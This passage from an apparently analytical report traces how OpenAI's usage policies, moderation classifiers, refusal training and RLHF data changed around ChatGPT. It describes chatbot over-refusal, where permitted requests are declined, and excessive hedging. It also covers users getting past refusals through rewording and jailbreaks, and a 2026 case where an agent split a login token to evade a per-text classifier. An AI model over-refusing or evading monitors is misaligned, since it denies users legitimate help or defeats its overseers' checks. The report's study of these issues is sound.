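The same revision set rules for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose and can share in an online store. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) reports that custom GPTs could not target children under 13 or ask people for sensitive identifiers, and that the store did not accept GPTs designed for romantic companionship. OpenAI needed some rules of this kind because it was running a store, but it is unknown whether it chose these particular rules because of earlier incidents.

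### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

On 29 January 2025 OpenAI clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws" in its usage policies, without naming the laws. It may have had in mind the European Union's AI Act, whose first bans took effect four days later. Several of OpenAI's current prohibitions closely resemble those bans, including one on inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons.

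In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its separate lists with one set of policies for all its products. Viral posts claimed that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical or legal questions. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite* reports that OpenAI's executives denied any change in how the model behaved. The rule on such advice prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved, and OpenAI had had similar rules since February 2023. The law firm Baker Donelson pointed out that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had made a similar revision in August and that states such as California had passed laws on AI in health care. Either might explain why OpenAI kept or reworded the rule, but not why it first adopted it.

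The current version applies this rule to people who build or offer tools that advise others. Read literally, it doesn't stop someone from asking ChatGPT about their own rash. OpenAI may have changed the wording because so many people misread the old version. If so, it learned from the public about drafting policies rather than about safety.

OpenAI published the latest revision of its usage policies on 21 October 2026, with effect from 20 November. Its summary, *We’re updating our Usage Policies*, gives only general reasons for the revision, which are to avoid excessive restrictions and protect users better. The most detailed new passage spells out an existing ban on using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them. OpenAI justifies the ban on safety grounds, saying that training on its models' outputs can pass on their capabilities without their safeguards. But the ban covers only models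 intended as alternatives to OpenAI's own, and competition explains that limit better than safety does, because someone who isn't competing with OpenAI can also produce a dangerous model.

The revision also incorporates OpenAI's existing principles for national security and law enforcement uses, which already required its approval and prohibited mass domestic surveillance. Companies that resell direct access to its models must also get approval in advance, but ordinary apps don't need it. OpenAI doesn't say why it singled out resellers. Past misuse is a possible reason, since OpenAI may find it harder to tell who is using a model through a reseller or to keep out people it has banned. Another possible reason is that a reseller could help a competitor collect training data.

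### Likely causes

OpenAI rarely gives a full explanation for a revision, so most of these attributions rest partly on timing and wording.

| Revision | Likely cause | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Feb 2021: ban on tweet and Instagram generators made explicit | Misuse, either observed or feared | Weak |
| 12 Mar 2021, 19 Jan, 9 Mar and 7 Jun 2022: more detail, simpler wording, new layout | Clarity | Moderate |
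| 4 Aug 2021: code generation | New product | Fairly strong |
| 15 Nov 2021: content guidelines | Observed misuse | Strong |
| 25 Oct and 9 Nov 2022: end of approval and registration | Customers' feedback, better monitoring | Strong |
| 15 Feb 2023: single set of rules | Clarity, perhaps ChatGPT's new users | Strong for clarity, weak for ChatGPT |
| 10 Jan 2024: military clause, custom GPTs | New customers and products | Strong |
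| 29 Jan 2025: legal prohibitions | Law | Strong, but which law is a guess |
| 29 Oct 2025: one policy for all products | Clarity, perhaps law | Moderate for clarity, weak for law |
| 21 Oct 2026: model training, national security, resellers, teenagers | Competition and clarity, perhaps misuse | Moderate for the first two, weak for misuse |

The attribution for the November 2021 revision is strong because the accounts of OpenAI, Steven Adler and Latitude all support it. No revision since ChatGPT's launch has comparable support. The best candidate is probably the 2026 clarification on children and teenagers, but OpenAI has not tied it to particular incidents.

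Klyman compared the usage policies of 30 developers in April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. OpenAI had 46 of them, and only Anthropic had more, with 69. Twenty-six developers explicitly prohibited misinformation, but only 21 explicitly prohibited sexual material involving children. Klyman took this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. This may be too harsh, because all 30 also banned illegal content in general, which would cover much of the child abuse material. But a company can still add a rule to protect itself, whether or not it has seen anyone do what the rule bans.

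### What OpenAI discloses about enforcement

OpenAI can apply a policy more strictly without changing its text, so it may have learned things from ChatGPT that its changelog doesn't show. Outsiders have few ways to find out. Klyman cites a review of 14 developers' transparency reports, in which ten disclosed some general details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason. Social media companies, by contrast, regularly publish reports on how they enforce their rules. OpenAI's threat reports describe selected cases, and its current policy offers an appeal, but neither shows how often OpenAI enforces a given rule or gets a decision wrong.

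Researchers can test the rules from outside, as the *Post* and Mozilla did, but strict enforcement can discourage them. Klyman cites a study that found none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for research, so a researcher who tries to provoke prohibited answers risks a ban. OpenAI's current policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. Users whose jailbreaks OpenAI used to train later models could lose their accounts under these rules.

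## How did content moderation change in 2023?

OpenAI had built most of ChatGPT's moderation system before launch, largely with text from API customers. In 2023 it trained GPT-4 to refuse more accurately and began using the model to apply OpenAI's written policies. It also withdrew one public tool and paused another. Only some of these changes seem to have depended on ChatGPT's users.

### Refusals and the classifier

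ChatGPT launched with two defences: refusals trained into the chatbot and a separate moderation classifier. Users can often get around a trained refusal by rewording the request. They can't persuade the classifier, which only scores text, but it may lack context. For example, it might flag "I will kill you" as violence even if the sentence comes from a novel.

Markov, Zhang and colleagues announced this classifier in *New and improved content moderation tooling* on 10 August 2022, as a free service for developers who used OpenAI's API. OpenAI did not make it for ChatGPT. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), by the same team, explains how they built it.

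### How OpenAI built the classifier

The team began with five categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. They added three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. The classifier gives each text a separate score between 0 and 1 for each of the eight. The team also defined what should not count, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted to criticise it.

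People then labelled examples according to written instructions. When labellers and OpenAI's auditors disagreed, the team discussed the case and made the instructions more specific. The team found that overall accuracy was a bad way to check a labeller's work, because someone who marked every text as harmless would nearly always be right. So for each category, the auditors checked ten texts that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had rated as probably undesired.

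Finding enough harmful prompts was harder. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, only 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats, so a labeller who read prompts at random would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones.

The solution was active learning, in which the current version of a model helps to choose the examples that people label next. Markov and colleagues took a large random sample of production traffic, meaning the real text that passes through a deployed system, and masked personal information. The classifier scored every text, and the team picked some for labelling in three ways:

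- They took some at random, so that part of the training data would still resemble ordinary use.
- They took some with high scores, which were likely to be violations.
- They took some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain and a label would teach it most.

They trained a new version on the labels and repeated the process.

To test the method, the team started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 texts from production traffic and chose about 2,000 to label. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning belonged in at least one undesired category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For hateful threats the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, or about 13 texts in a batch of 2,000 compared with at most one.

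### How much the real traffic helped

Markov and colleagues also measured how much training on real traffic improved the classifier. They trained one version on about 90,000 public texts, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and a third on all of that plus 60,000 labelled texts from production traffic. They tested all three on other production texts. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and a high score means a classifier can catch most violations with few false alarms.

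| Category | Public text | Plus synthetic text | Plus production text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |

The third version had more data in total, which could explain part of its lead. But the 69,000 synthetic examples had barely improved the self-harm score, while a smaller number of real examples raised it about sevenfold. This is some of the best published evidence that OpenAI learned something from real use that it could not easily have learned otherwise.

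All of the data came from the API, since ChatGPT did not exist yet. According to the paper, every customer whose data was used for training had consented. So the experiment supports the weak claim about deployment but not the strong one.

The paper gives a reason to expect that ChatGPT's traffic would also be useful. Classifiers trained on public datasets did badly on API traffic partly because the texts were different. For example, API prompts were much longer than tweets and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. Chatbot conversations differ from both, so a classifier trained on API text probably needed to train on some of them too. Only about 5% of the classifier's training examples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested it on those languages before OpenAI released it worldwide.

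A beta test could have supplied many of those conversations. At the rate in the paper, finding 100 hateful threats would take roughly 590,000 prompts, which 5,000 testers could produce by sending about 120 each. This assumes testers would write threats as often as other users, which they might not if they knew OpenAI was reading their prompts.

### The labellers in Kenya

OpenAI also paid people to read and label harmful text. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, reported that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm, starting in November 2021. Sama's workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that their work contributed to a detection tool that it eventually built into ChatGPT.

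About three dozen people worked on the project in three teams. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Three workers said they were expected to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the number at 70 and said workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

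Accounts of the support these workers received conflict. The workers said that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful, while Sama said that licensed therapists were available at any time. Markov and colleagues wrote that counsellors had vetted all their labellers beforehand and that labellers could opt out whenever they wanted, but they did not name the labellers' employers, so they may have been describing other workers. OpenAI told TIME that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and its description of the safeguards was based on what it had understood Sama to offer.

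Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, and delivered its last batch in March. It blamed a separate pilot in which OpenAI had asked for images, some of them in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Four workers said their managers had instead blamed TIME's recent article about Sama's work for Facebook.

This labelling ended at least eight months before ChatGPT's launch, so it can't have been a response to what ChatGPT's users did. It also complicates the idea that keeping a model in the laboratory avoids hurting people, because someone has to read abusive text before a classifier can learn to recognise it. The workers who read it earned less per hour than the price of a cup of coffee in San Francisco. TIME later profiled one of them, Richard Mathenge, who was among 150 African workers who voted to form a union in May 2023.

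### Where to set the threshold

A classifier only produces a score, so OpenAI has to decide how high the score must be before the system warns the user or blocks the text. This is difficult when violations are rare.

At the rate of 0.04%, 400 in a million messages involve self-harm. A low threshold might catch 90% of those and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, while a high threshold might catch 60% and wrongly flag 0.05%. These error rates are invented, but the arithmetic works in much the same way with others.

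| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm messages flagged | 360 | 240 |
| Self-harm messages missed | 40 | 160 |
| Other messages flagged | 9,996 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 3.5% | 32% |

The low threshold catches 120 more of the messages it should flag, but it also raises about 9,500 more false alarms, or roughly 79 for each extra catch. That may be acceptable if the system only shows a line of text with a helpline number, but probably not if it blocks the message or OpenAI bans the account.

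False alarms are also more common for text about some groups than others. An early version of the classifier marked the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence because so much of its training text insulted black women. Markov and colleagues reduced the problem with synthetic examples that labeled an insult hateful when it described a group of people and harmless when it described a blanket. But the classifier could still give a text a higher hate score because it contained the word "gay".

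The same trade-off applies to the chatbot's own refusals. In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that training the model to be more cautious about facts also made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. A developer who counts only harmful answers will therefore tend to produce a chatbot that over-refuses, meaning that it refuses requests the rules allow.

### New labels and better refusals

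OpenAI left harassment out of the first public version of the classifier because it was still working on that category. By the end of summer 2023, it had added harassment, along with separate self-harm labels for people who say they intend to hurt themselves and for text that explains how to do it. The intent label makes sense for a chatbot that people confide in, but OpenAI did not say whether ChatGPT's conversations prompted the change. It also seems not to have published figures for these updates like those in the 2022 paper.

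OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and described its safety training in much more detail than before. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), earlier training had led to models answering some harmful requests and refusing some harmless ones, partly because the instructions to labellers were too vague. For example, an early GPT-4 gave a general outline of how to make a bomb but refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes.

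To correct both faults, OpenAI used GPT-4 itself as a grader. The grader receives the user's prompt, the chatbot's answer and a set of written criteria, and sorts the answer into one of four classes: a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style (evasive or rambling, for example), an answer with prohibited content, or a safe answer. Training rewards the chatbot for refusing prompts that ask for something harmful and for answering prompts that OpenAI knows to be safe. The reward for answering stops the chatbot from learning that a refusal is always the safest choice.

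According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also followed the company's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects, such as medical advice and self-harm. OpenAI got these figures by counting both models' wrong responses to sets of disallowed and sensitive prompts. In a separate test with prompts designed to elicit toxic text, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

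The 82% reduction in answers to harmful requests from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is relative. It would be the same if GPT-3.5 had answered 50 of 100 harmful requests and GPT-4 had answered nine, or if GPT-3.5 had answered all 100 and GPT-4 had answered 18. In the report's section on safety, OpenAI does not state how many prompts it used or who wrote them. The figure also does not describe real conversations, in which a determined user will try again after a refusal. OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked.

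OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 real prompts from ChatGPT and the API, and reviewers preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. But OpenAI had first removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content, so the comparison tested helpfulness and not how the models handled such prompts.

OpenAI had been adding ChatGPT users' jailbreaks to its training data, which probably helped improve GPT-4's refusals. The safety section of the "GPT-4 Technical Report" doesn't mention those users. It credits more than 50 outside experts who red-teamed GPT-4 before its release, and whose findings led OpenAI to collect more training data on dangerous chemicals.

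### GPT-4 as a moderator

On 15 August 2023, OpenAI described a way to use GPT-4 for writing and applying moderation rules. In OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), the process goes like this:

1. Policy experts write a rule and label a small number of examples according to it.
2. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples, without access to the experts' answers.
3. The experts look at the disagreements, ask GPT-4 to give reasons for its labels, and clarify the rule where its wording was ambiguous.
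4. They repeat the second and third steps until they are satisfied.

GPT-4 can then label text in bulk, or OpenAI can use its labels to train a much smaller and cheaper classifier. Search Engine Journal describes an example from the announcement in which a reviewer had put a text in the category for promoting non-violent harm, but GPT-4 labeled it as non-violating. GPT-4's explanation showed the reviewer where the rule was unclear.

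OpenAI had done something similar in 2022, when auditors and labellers argued over difficult cases and rewrote the instructions. The new method differed mainly in speed. OpenAI said it cut policy development from months to hours, because nobody had to train a large group of people on each new version. The method would also spare moderators some of the reading that had upset Sama's workers.

Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reported that OpenAI had found GPT-4 better than people with light training but worse than experienced moderators. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* called the company "a bit too trusting" in its headline and described some of OpenAI's claims as perhaps questionable. OpenAI itself warned that GPT-4's judgements could be biased and that people would have to keep checking them. It also listed consistency as an advantage, but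 consistency only helps if the rule is good, and a model that consistently misreads a rule will repeat the same mistake, while human moderators' mistakes will vary.

Speed matters to the argument for learning from deployment, because a company that needs six months to turn an observation into a rule will learn slowly however many users it has. But the method starts only after someone has noticed a problem and written a policy about it. OpenAI said it was still experimenting with ways for models to detect unknown risks. The small set of examples in the first step could also come from a beta or the experts' imagination as easily as from the public.

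### Two tools that OpenAI pulled back

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a free tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Teachers badly wanted such a tool, but in OpenAI's own evaluation it labelled only 26% of AI-written texts as likely AI-written, and it put the same label on 9% of texts written by people. At those rates, in a class of 100 pupils where 20 had used ChatGPT to write their essays, the tool would flag about five of those 20 and seven of the other 80.

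OpenAI withdrew the detector on 20 July, citing its low accuracy. It already knew the detector was inaccurate when it released it, because it published both error rates that day and warned against using the detector as the main basis for a decision. OpenAI may have learned from six months of public use that people ignored the warning, or that it would not be able to improve the detector as it had hoped, but it did not say so.

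Web browsing offers stronger support for public release. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI began offering paying subscribers a version of ChatGPT that could read web pages. It switched the feature off on 3 July because users who asked for the full text of a page could sometimes get it, even if the publisher charged for access. OpenAI restored the feature in late September.

OpenAI does seem to have learned of the paywall problem from use, and it responded quickly. Only subscribers had the feature, so access was already narrower than for ChatGPT as a whole, but OpenAI could have limited it further. If the testers had included a publisher, or just someone without a newspaper subscription, they could have found the problem within minutes by asking for a paywalled article.

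### Did ChatGPT get worse?

Many users complained in 2023 that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested this by asking the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions.

Some of the largest changes were in how often the models refused to answer. On 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly, GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. GPT-4's responses to these questions also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining why it refused. On 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls, GPT-4 gave an answer 97.6% of the time in March but only 22.1% in June, when it tended to reply that it had no personal opinions.

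The drop on sensitive questions is an improvement by the study's own standard. It can't show whether over-refusal got worse, because testing that requires harmless questions that sound dangerous. The poll questions are a better test of over-refusal. A user who wanted the model to pick an option would have found the June version less useful, but OpenAI had told its reviewers that ChatGPT should not take sides on controversial topics, so the company may have wanted many of these refusals.

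The first version of the study made headlines for its finding that GPT-4 had become far worse at determining whether a number was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that all 500 numbers in the test were primes. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023), they found that the March version's answer was nearly always "prime" and the June version's was nearly always "composite". They found no decline when they tested 500 composite numbers.

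AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued more broadly that the study's readers had confused capability with behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and which developers don't repeat. Fine-tuning comes later and strongly affects how the model responds to a particular prompt. An update can therefore make an old prompt fail even though the model can still do the task. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence that the model had lost capabilities, only that people needed slightly different prompts to use them.

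Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. So lopsided data did not fully explain the decline on this task, and the March version was not just guessing. But the cause fits the critics' distinction rather well. The prompt told the model to reason step by step. The March version did so, writing 638 characters on average, while the June version mostly gave only the answer, in about four characters. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%.

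On a test of programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June answers worked. GPT-4 had got better at programming but worse at following the instruction to write only code. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to tell whether the models were improving or declining in general.

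For anyone who had built software on GPT-4, a change in behaviour could be just as disruptive as a loss of capability. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) was sceptical that GPT-4 had declined, but thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story. OpenAI could have discovered the changes without the public's help, since it had both versions and three researchers were able to compare them using a list of questions.

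### Moderation since 2023

OpenAI has kept both of the defences that ChatGPT launched with, but it has changed the models they use. In September 2024 it replaced the free classifier with one based on GPT-4o, which could check images as well as text. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that decide whether a piece of text breaks a written policy. OpenAI had used GPT-4 in a similar way in 2023, but anyone can download the new models and supply their own rules.

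By 2026 the harder problem was AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. In one case that year, a login token was split into two fragments, neither of which looked like a token. A classifier that scores one text at a time would have had trouble detecting this. OpenAI addressed the problem with a monitor for whole sequences of actions, which it developed through limited internal use.

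## How did users' conversations and ratings become training data?

OpenAI trains later models partly on what people type into ChatGPT and how they respond to its answers. In 2023 it said that users' error reports had helped make GPT-4 more accurate, but it published too little for anyone to check how much. That year, after a data leak and an order from Italy's data protection authority, it gave users more control over whether it could train on their conversations.

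### Four ways to use a conversation

ChatGPT's underlying model doesn't change while someone is talking to it. OpenAI stores the conversation and may later use it to train, test or choose another version. It can do this in four ways:

- **Prompts** show what people ask for. Labellers or another model can then write or judge answers to them, even if the user never gave an opinion.
- **Reported errors** can become test questions. They can also become training examples once somebody has identified a better answer.
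- **Ratings**, given with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, show whether a particular user liked a particular answer.
- **A/B tests** give two versions to different random groups of users and compare how they respond, which helps OpenAI decide which version to keep.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT when a museum opens and it gives the wrong time. The prompt shows only that people ask about opening hours. A thumbs-down shows that this user was unhappy, but not why; the answer may have been too long. If the user also gives the correct time, a reviewer can check it and turn the exchange into a test question. In an A/B test, the thumbs-down counts against the version that gave the answer.

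### How a reward model learns from a comparison

RLHF's scoring model, or reward model, learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, after a person has chosen the better one. For each pair, training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected))

Here x is the prompt, y_preferred is the answer the person chose, y_rejected is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between the two answers' scores into the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's choice.

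OpenAI's launch post compares two answers to a prompt about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, while the older InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. Suppose a labeller prefers ChatGPT's answer, but the reward model scores it 0.5 and the other answer 1.5. The difference is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss is about 1.31. If training reverses the two scores, the difference becomes 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss falls to about 0.31.

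The reward model learns most from the pairs it gets wrong. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's with a strength of 1 − σ, which is 0.73 before the reversal and 0.27 after it. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so if the labeller had preferred the story about an excited Columbus, the reward model would have learned to favour that.

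When OpenAI trains the chatbot on these scores, it subtracts a penalty if the chatbot strays too far from its starting version. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was in that version, the penalty is about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) times a constant that the developers choose. Without the penalty, the chatbot might start producing strange text that scores well but that nobody would like.

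A thumbs-down doesn't fit the formula directly, because it applies to a single answer, with no preferred alternative. OpenAI can ask labellers to compare the disliked answer with others, or it can train a model to predict users' ratings and use the predictions as a reward. The second method gives users' approval a much more direct influence on training. OpenAI used such a reward in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

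### InstructGPT's customers and labellers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, the best-documented case of OpenAI training on customers' data. API customers supplied most of the prompts, but hired labellers supplied the preferences.

OpenAI couldn't start with customers' prompts, because people seldom gave GPT-3 direct instructions. Labellers wrote the first prompts, basing some on uses that people had described in their applications to the API waitlist. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on the labellers' work and put it on the Playground, a web page where API customers could try out models. Customers then began to write the kind of instructions OpenAI needed. People adapt their requests to what a product seems able to do, which is a good argument for some form of deployment.

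Playground customers saw a recurring notice that OpenAI could train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues did not use prompts from customers' finished apps. They took at most 200 prompts from each customer, dropped near-duplicates and filtered out personal information from the training data. They also tested the model on prompts from customers whose data they had not used for training. The data went into three stages of training:

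| Stage | Training prompts | Source of prompts | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | About 13,000 | Customers and labellers | A written answer |
| Training the reward model | About 33,000 | Customers and labellers | A ranking of several answers |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 | Customers only | Nothing |

For the second stage, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so 33,000 prompts would yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. At first the team shuffled all the pairs together. Because each answer appeared in several pairs, the reward model trained on the same text repeatedly and overfitted, learning the particular examples too closely. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem.

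About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, labelled the data. OpenAI chose them partly for their ability to spot harmful text. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance on a choice between two answers. Usually only one labeller judged each comparison, so the team often could not see where others would have disagreed. Reward models trained on some labellers' preferences predicted those of the other labellers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers used in training.

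The labellers saw what customers typed but didn't know why they had typed it. For a while the team asked them to mark potentially harmful answers, then stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the text. The labellers' preferences are therefore only estimates of what customers wanted, and are even less reliable for judging whether an answer was safe.

The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But because InstructGPT was better at following instructions, including bad ones, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible.

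### What customers' prompts added

Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. They compared the resulting models with a baseline, the model from the first stage in the table, which had learned from only about 13,000 prompts with written answers. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred the FLAN model to the baseline about 30% of the time, the T0 model about 27% of the time, and InstructGPT 73% of the time.

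The researchers thought the academic datasets had the wrong mix of tasks. Those datasets contain a lot of classification and question answering because these are easy to score automatically, but the two tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the prompts, because the baseline also learned from answers that OpenAI's labellers had written following OpenAI's instructions, and labellers hired by the same company judged the results. The test prompts also came from the same kind of customer as the training prompts, which gave InstructGPT a further advantage. Still, a model trained on a million academic examples lost fairly heavily to one trained on 13,000 examples closer to real use, and the labellers' taste seems unlikely to explain all of that difference.

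OpenAI didn't need the general public to collect this data. For most of the project, it admitted API customers from a waitlist. With a limit of 200 prompts per customer, as few as 155 customers could have supplied the 31,000 prompts for the final stage, although the real number was probably higher. A small group has its own bias, and this one was tilted towards the networks of OpenAI's employees, who were the first people on the waitlist. A more varied group of beta users could have reduced that bias.

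### What ChatGPT's users did for GPT-4

GPT-4 finished its main training in August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT launched, so ChatGPT's users could influence it mainly through later fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company used two methods to reduce hallucinations (false or unsupported statements presented as fact).

The first method dealt with false claims about the world. OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue, gathered labelled comparisons, and trained its reward models on them. The flags showed where ChatGPT went wrong, but they didn't provide the comparisons that reward models need. OpenAI doesn't say who labelled these comparisons, though hired trainers generally supplied its ranking data.

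The second method used synthetic data to deal with answers that were supposed to rely on a given text but added something to it. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed the hallucinations in its own answer and rewrote the answer without them. If it then found no more hallucinations, OpenAI kept the original and the new answer as a comparison for the reward model. Otherwise GPT-4 tried again, up to five times.

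On OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world and 29 points higher at not adding information to a text it was given. OpenAI tackled the second problem with synthetic data rather than users' reports. The larger gain doesn't prove that synthetic data worked better, because the tests may not be equally difficult and GPT-4 was a more capable model to begin with. But OpenAI evidently could make large gains in accuracy without users' reports.

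In April 2023, OpenAI called answers that users had flagged "a main source of data" for improving GPT-4's accuracy. It said GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. The launch announcement, *GPT-4*, shows that the 40% figure came from nine internal tests on different topics, which OpenAI had designed to provoke errors. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with a person's ideal response.

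OpenAI gives the gain on the nine tests as 19 percentage points. If "40% more likely to produce factual content" describes the same gain in relative terms, GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%, which means GPT-4 still got about a third of the answers wrong. Most everyday questions are easier than the test questions, so both models were probably right more often in ordinary use, and the difference between them may have been smaller. The 40% claim is therefore too broad a description of the result.

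OpenAI published a chart of the scores but not the questions or answers. It also did not disclose how it built its datasets or trained the model, citing competition and safety.

The test may have been unfair to GPT-3.5. OpenAI reviewed flagged answers, established the correct facts where it could, and used the results for testing as well as training. It doesn't say whether this test set was among the nine or how it kept test questions out of the training data. A test made from a model's known mistakes will make that model look worse than it is. For example, two models might each answer 80% of questions correctly but make unrelated mistakes. On a test made up only of the first model's errors, the first would score 0% and the second about 80%. OpenAI's tests can't have been that lopsided, because GPT-3.5 seems to have got nearly half the answers right, but they may still have been biased against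 it to a lesser degree.

OpenAI has not published a comparison of GPT-4 trained with and without the flagged answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from users. It had made a similar comparison for its moderation classifier, with and without production traffic. On TruthfulQA, a public test of common misconceptions, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before RLHF and much better afterwards, which suggests that fine-tuning mattered a good deal. But the fine-tuning also included labellers' rankings and synthetic comparisons, and OpenAI did not check whether any of the test's questions had got into the fine-tuning data.

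Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023) reported that a week after the launch, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found GPT-4 more likely than GPT-3.5 to spread misinformation when prompted to. This may not contradict OpenAI's result, since a model can make fewer mistakes when someone wants the truth and also be more willing to write a false story on request. Flagged errors help reduce the mistakes, but someone who asked for propaganda and got it has no reason to flag the answer.

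OpenAI also used users' prompts to train GPT-4 to refuse forbidden requests. It took its main set of prompts from production traffic, with users' consent, and added others from red-teamers, existing datasets and its own models. It also had models rewrite forbidden requests as harmless ones that looked almost the same, to teach GPT-4 to tell the two apart. OpenAI says that data from earlier use made GPT-4 less vulnerable to jailbreaks, but does not quantify the effect.

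### What a rating measures

Ratings are voluntary, so the people who give them may not be typical. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them leave a rating, while 4% of the 100 dissatisfied users do. OpenAI would get nine thumbs-up and four thumbs-down, so 31% of the ratings would be negative although only 10% of users were dissatisfied. An A/B test partly avoids this problem, because users in both groups have similar rating habits. It can still mislead if one version changes who leaves ratings, or if people like something that is bad for them.

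Training on the preferences of paid labellers can produce unwanted behaviour, even when the labellers have written instructions. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to its trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging arose partly because they had told their labellers to reward answers that acknowledged the limits of what a model can know.

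Fine-tuning also made GPT-4's confidence in its answers less reliable. According to OpenAI, the model's confidence on a multiple-choice test closely matched how often it was right before fine-tuning, but the match was much poorer afterwards. OpenAI didn't say which part of the fine-tuning caused this, but people who don't know the correct answer can easily prefer a confident one.

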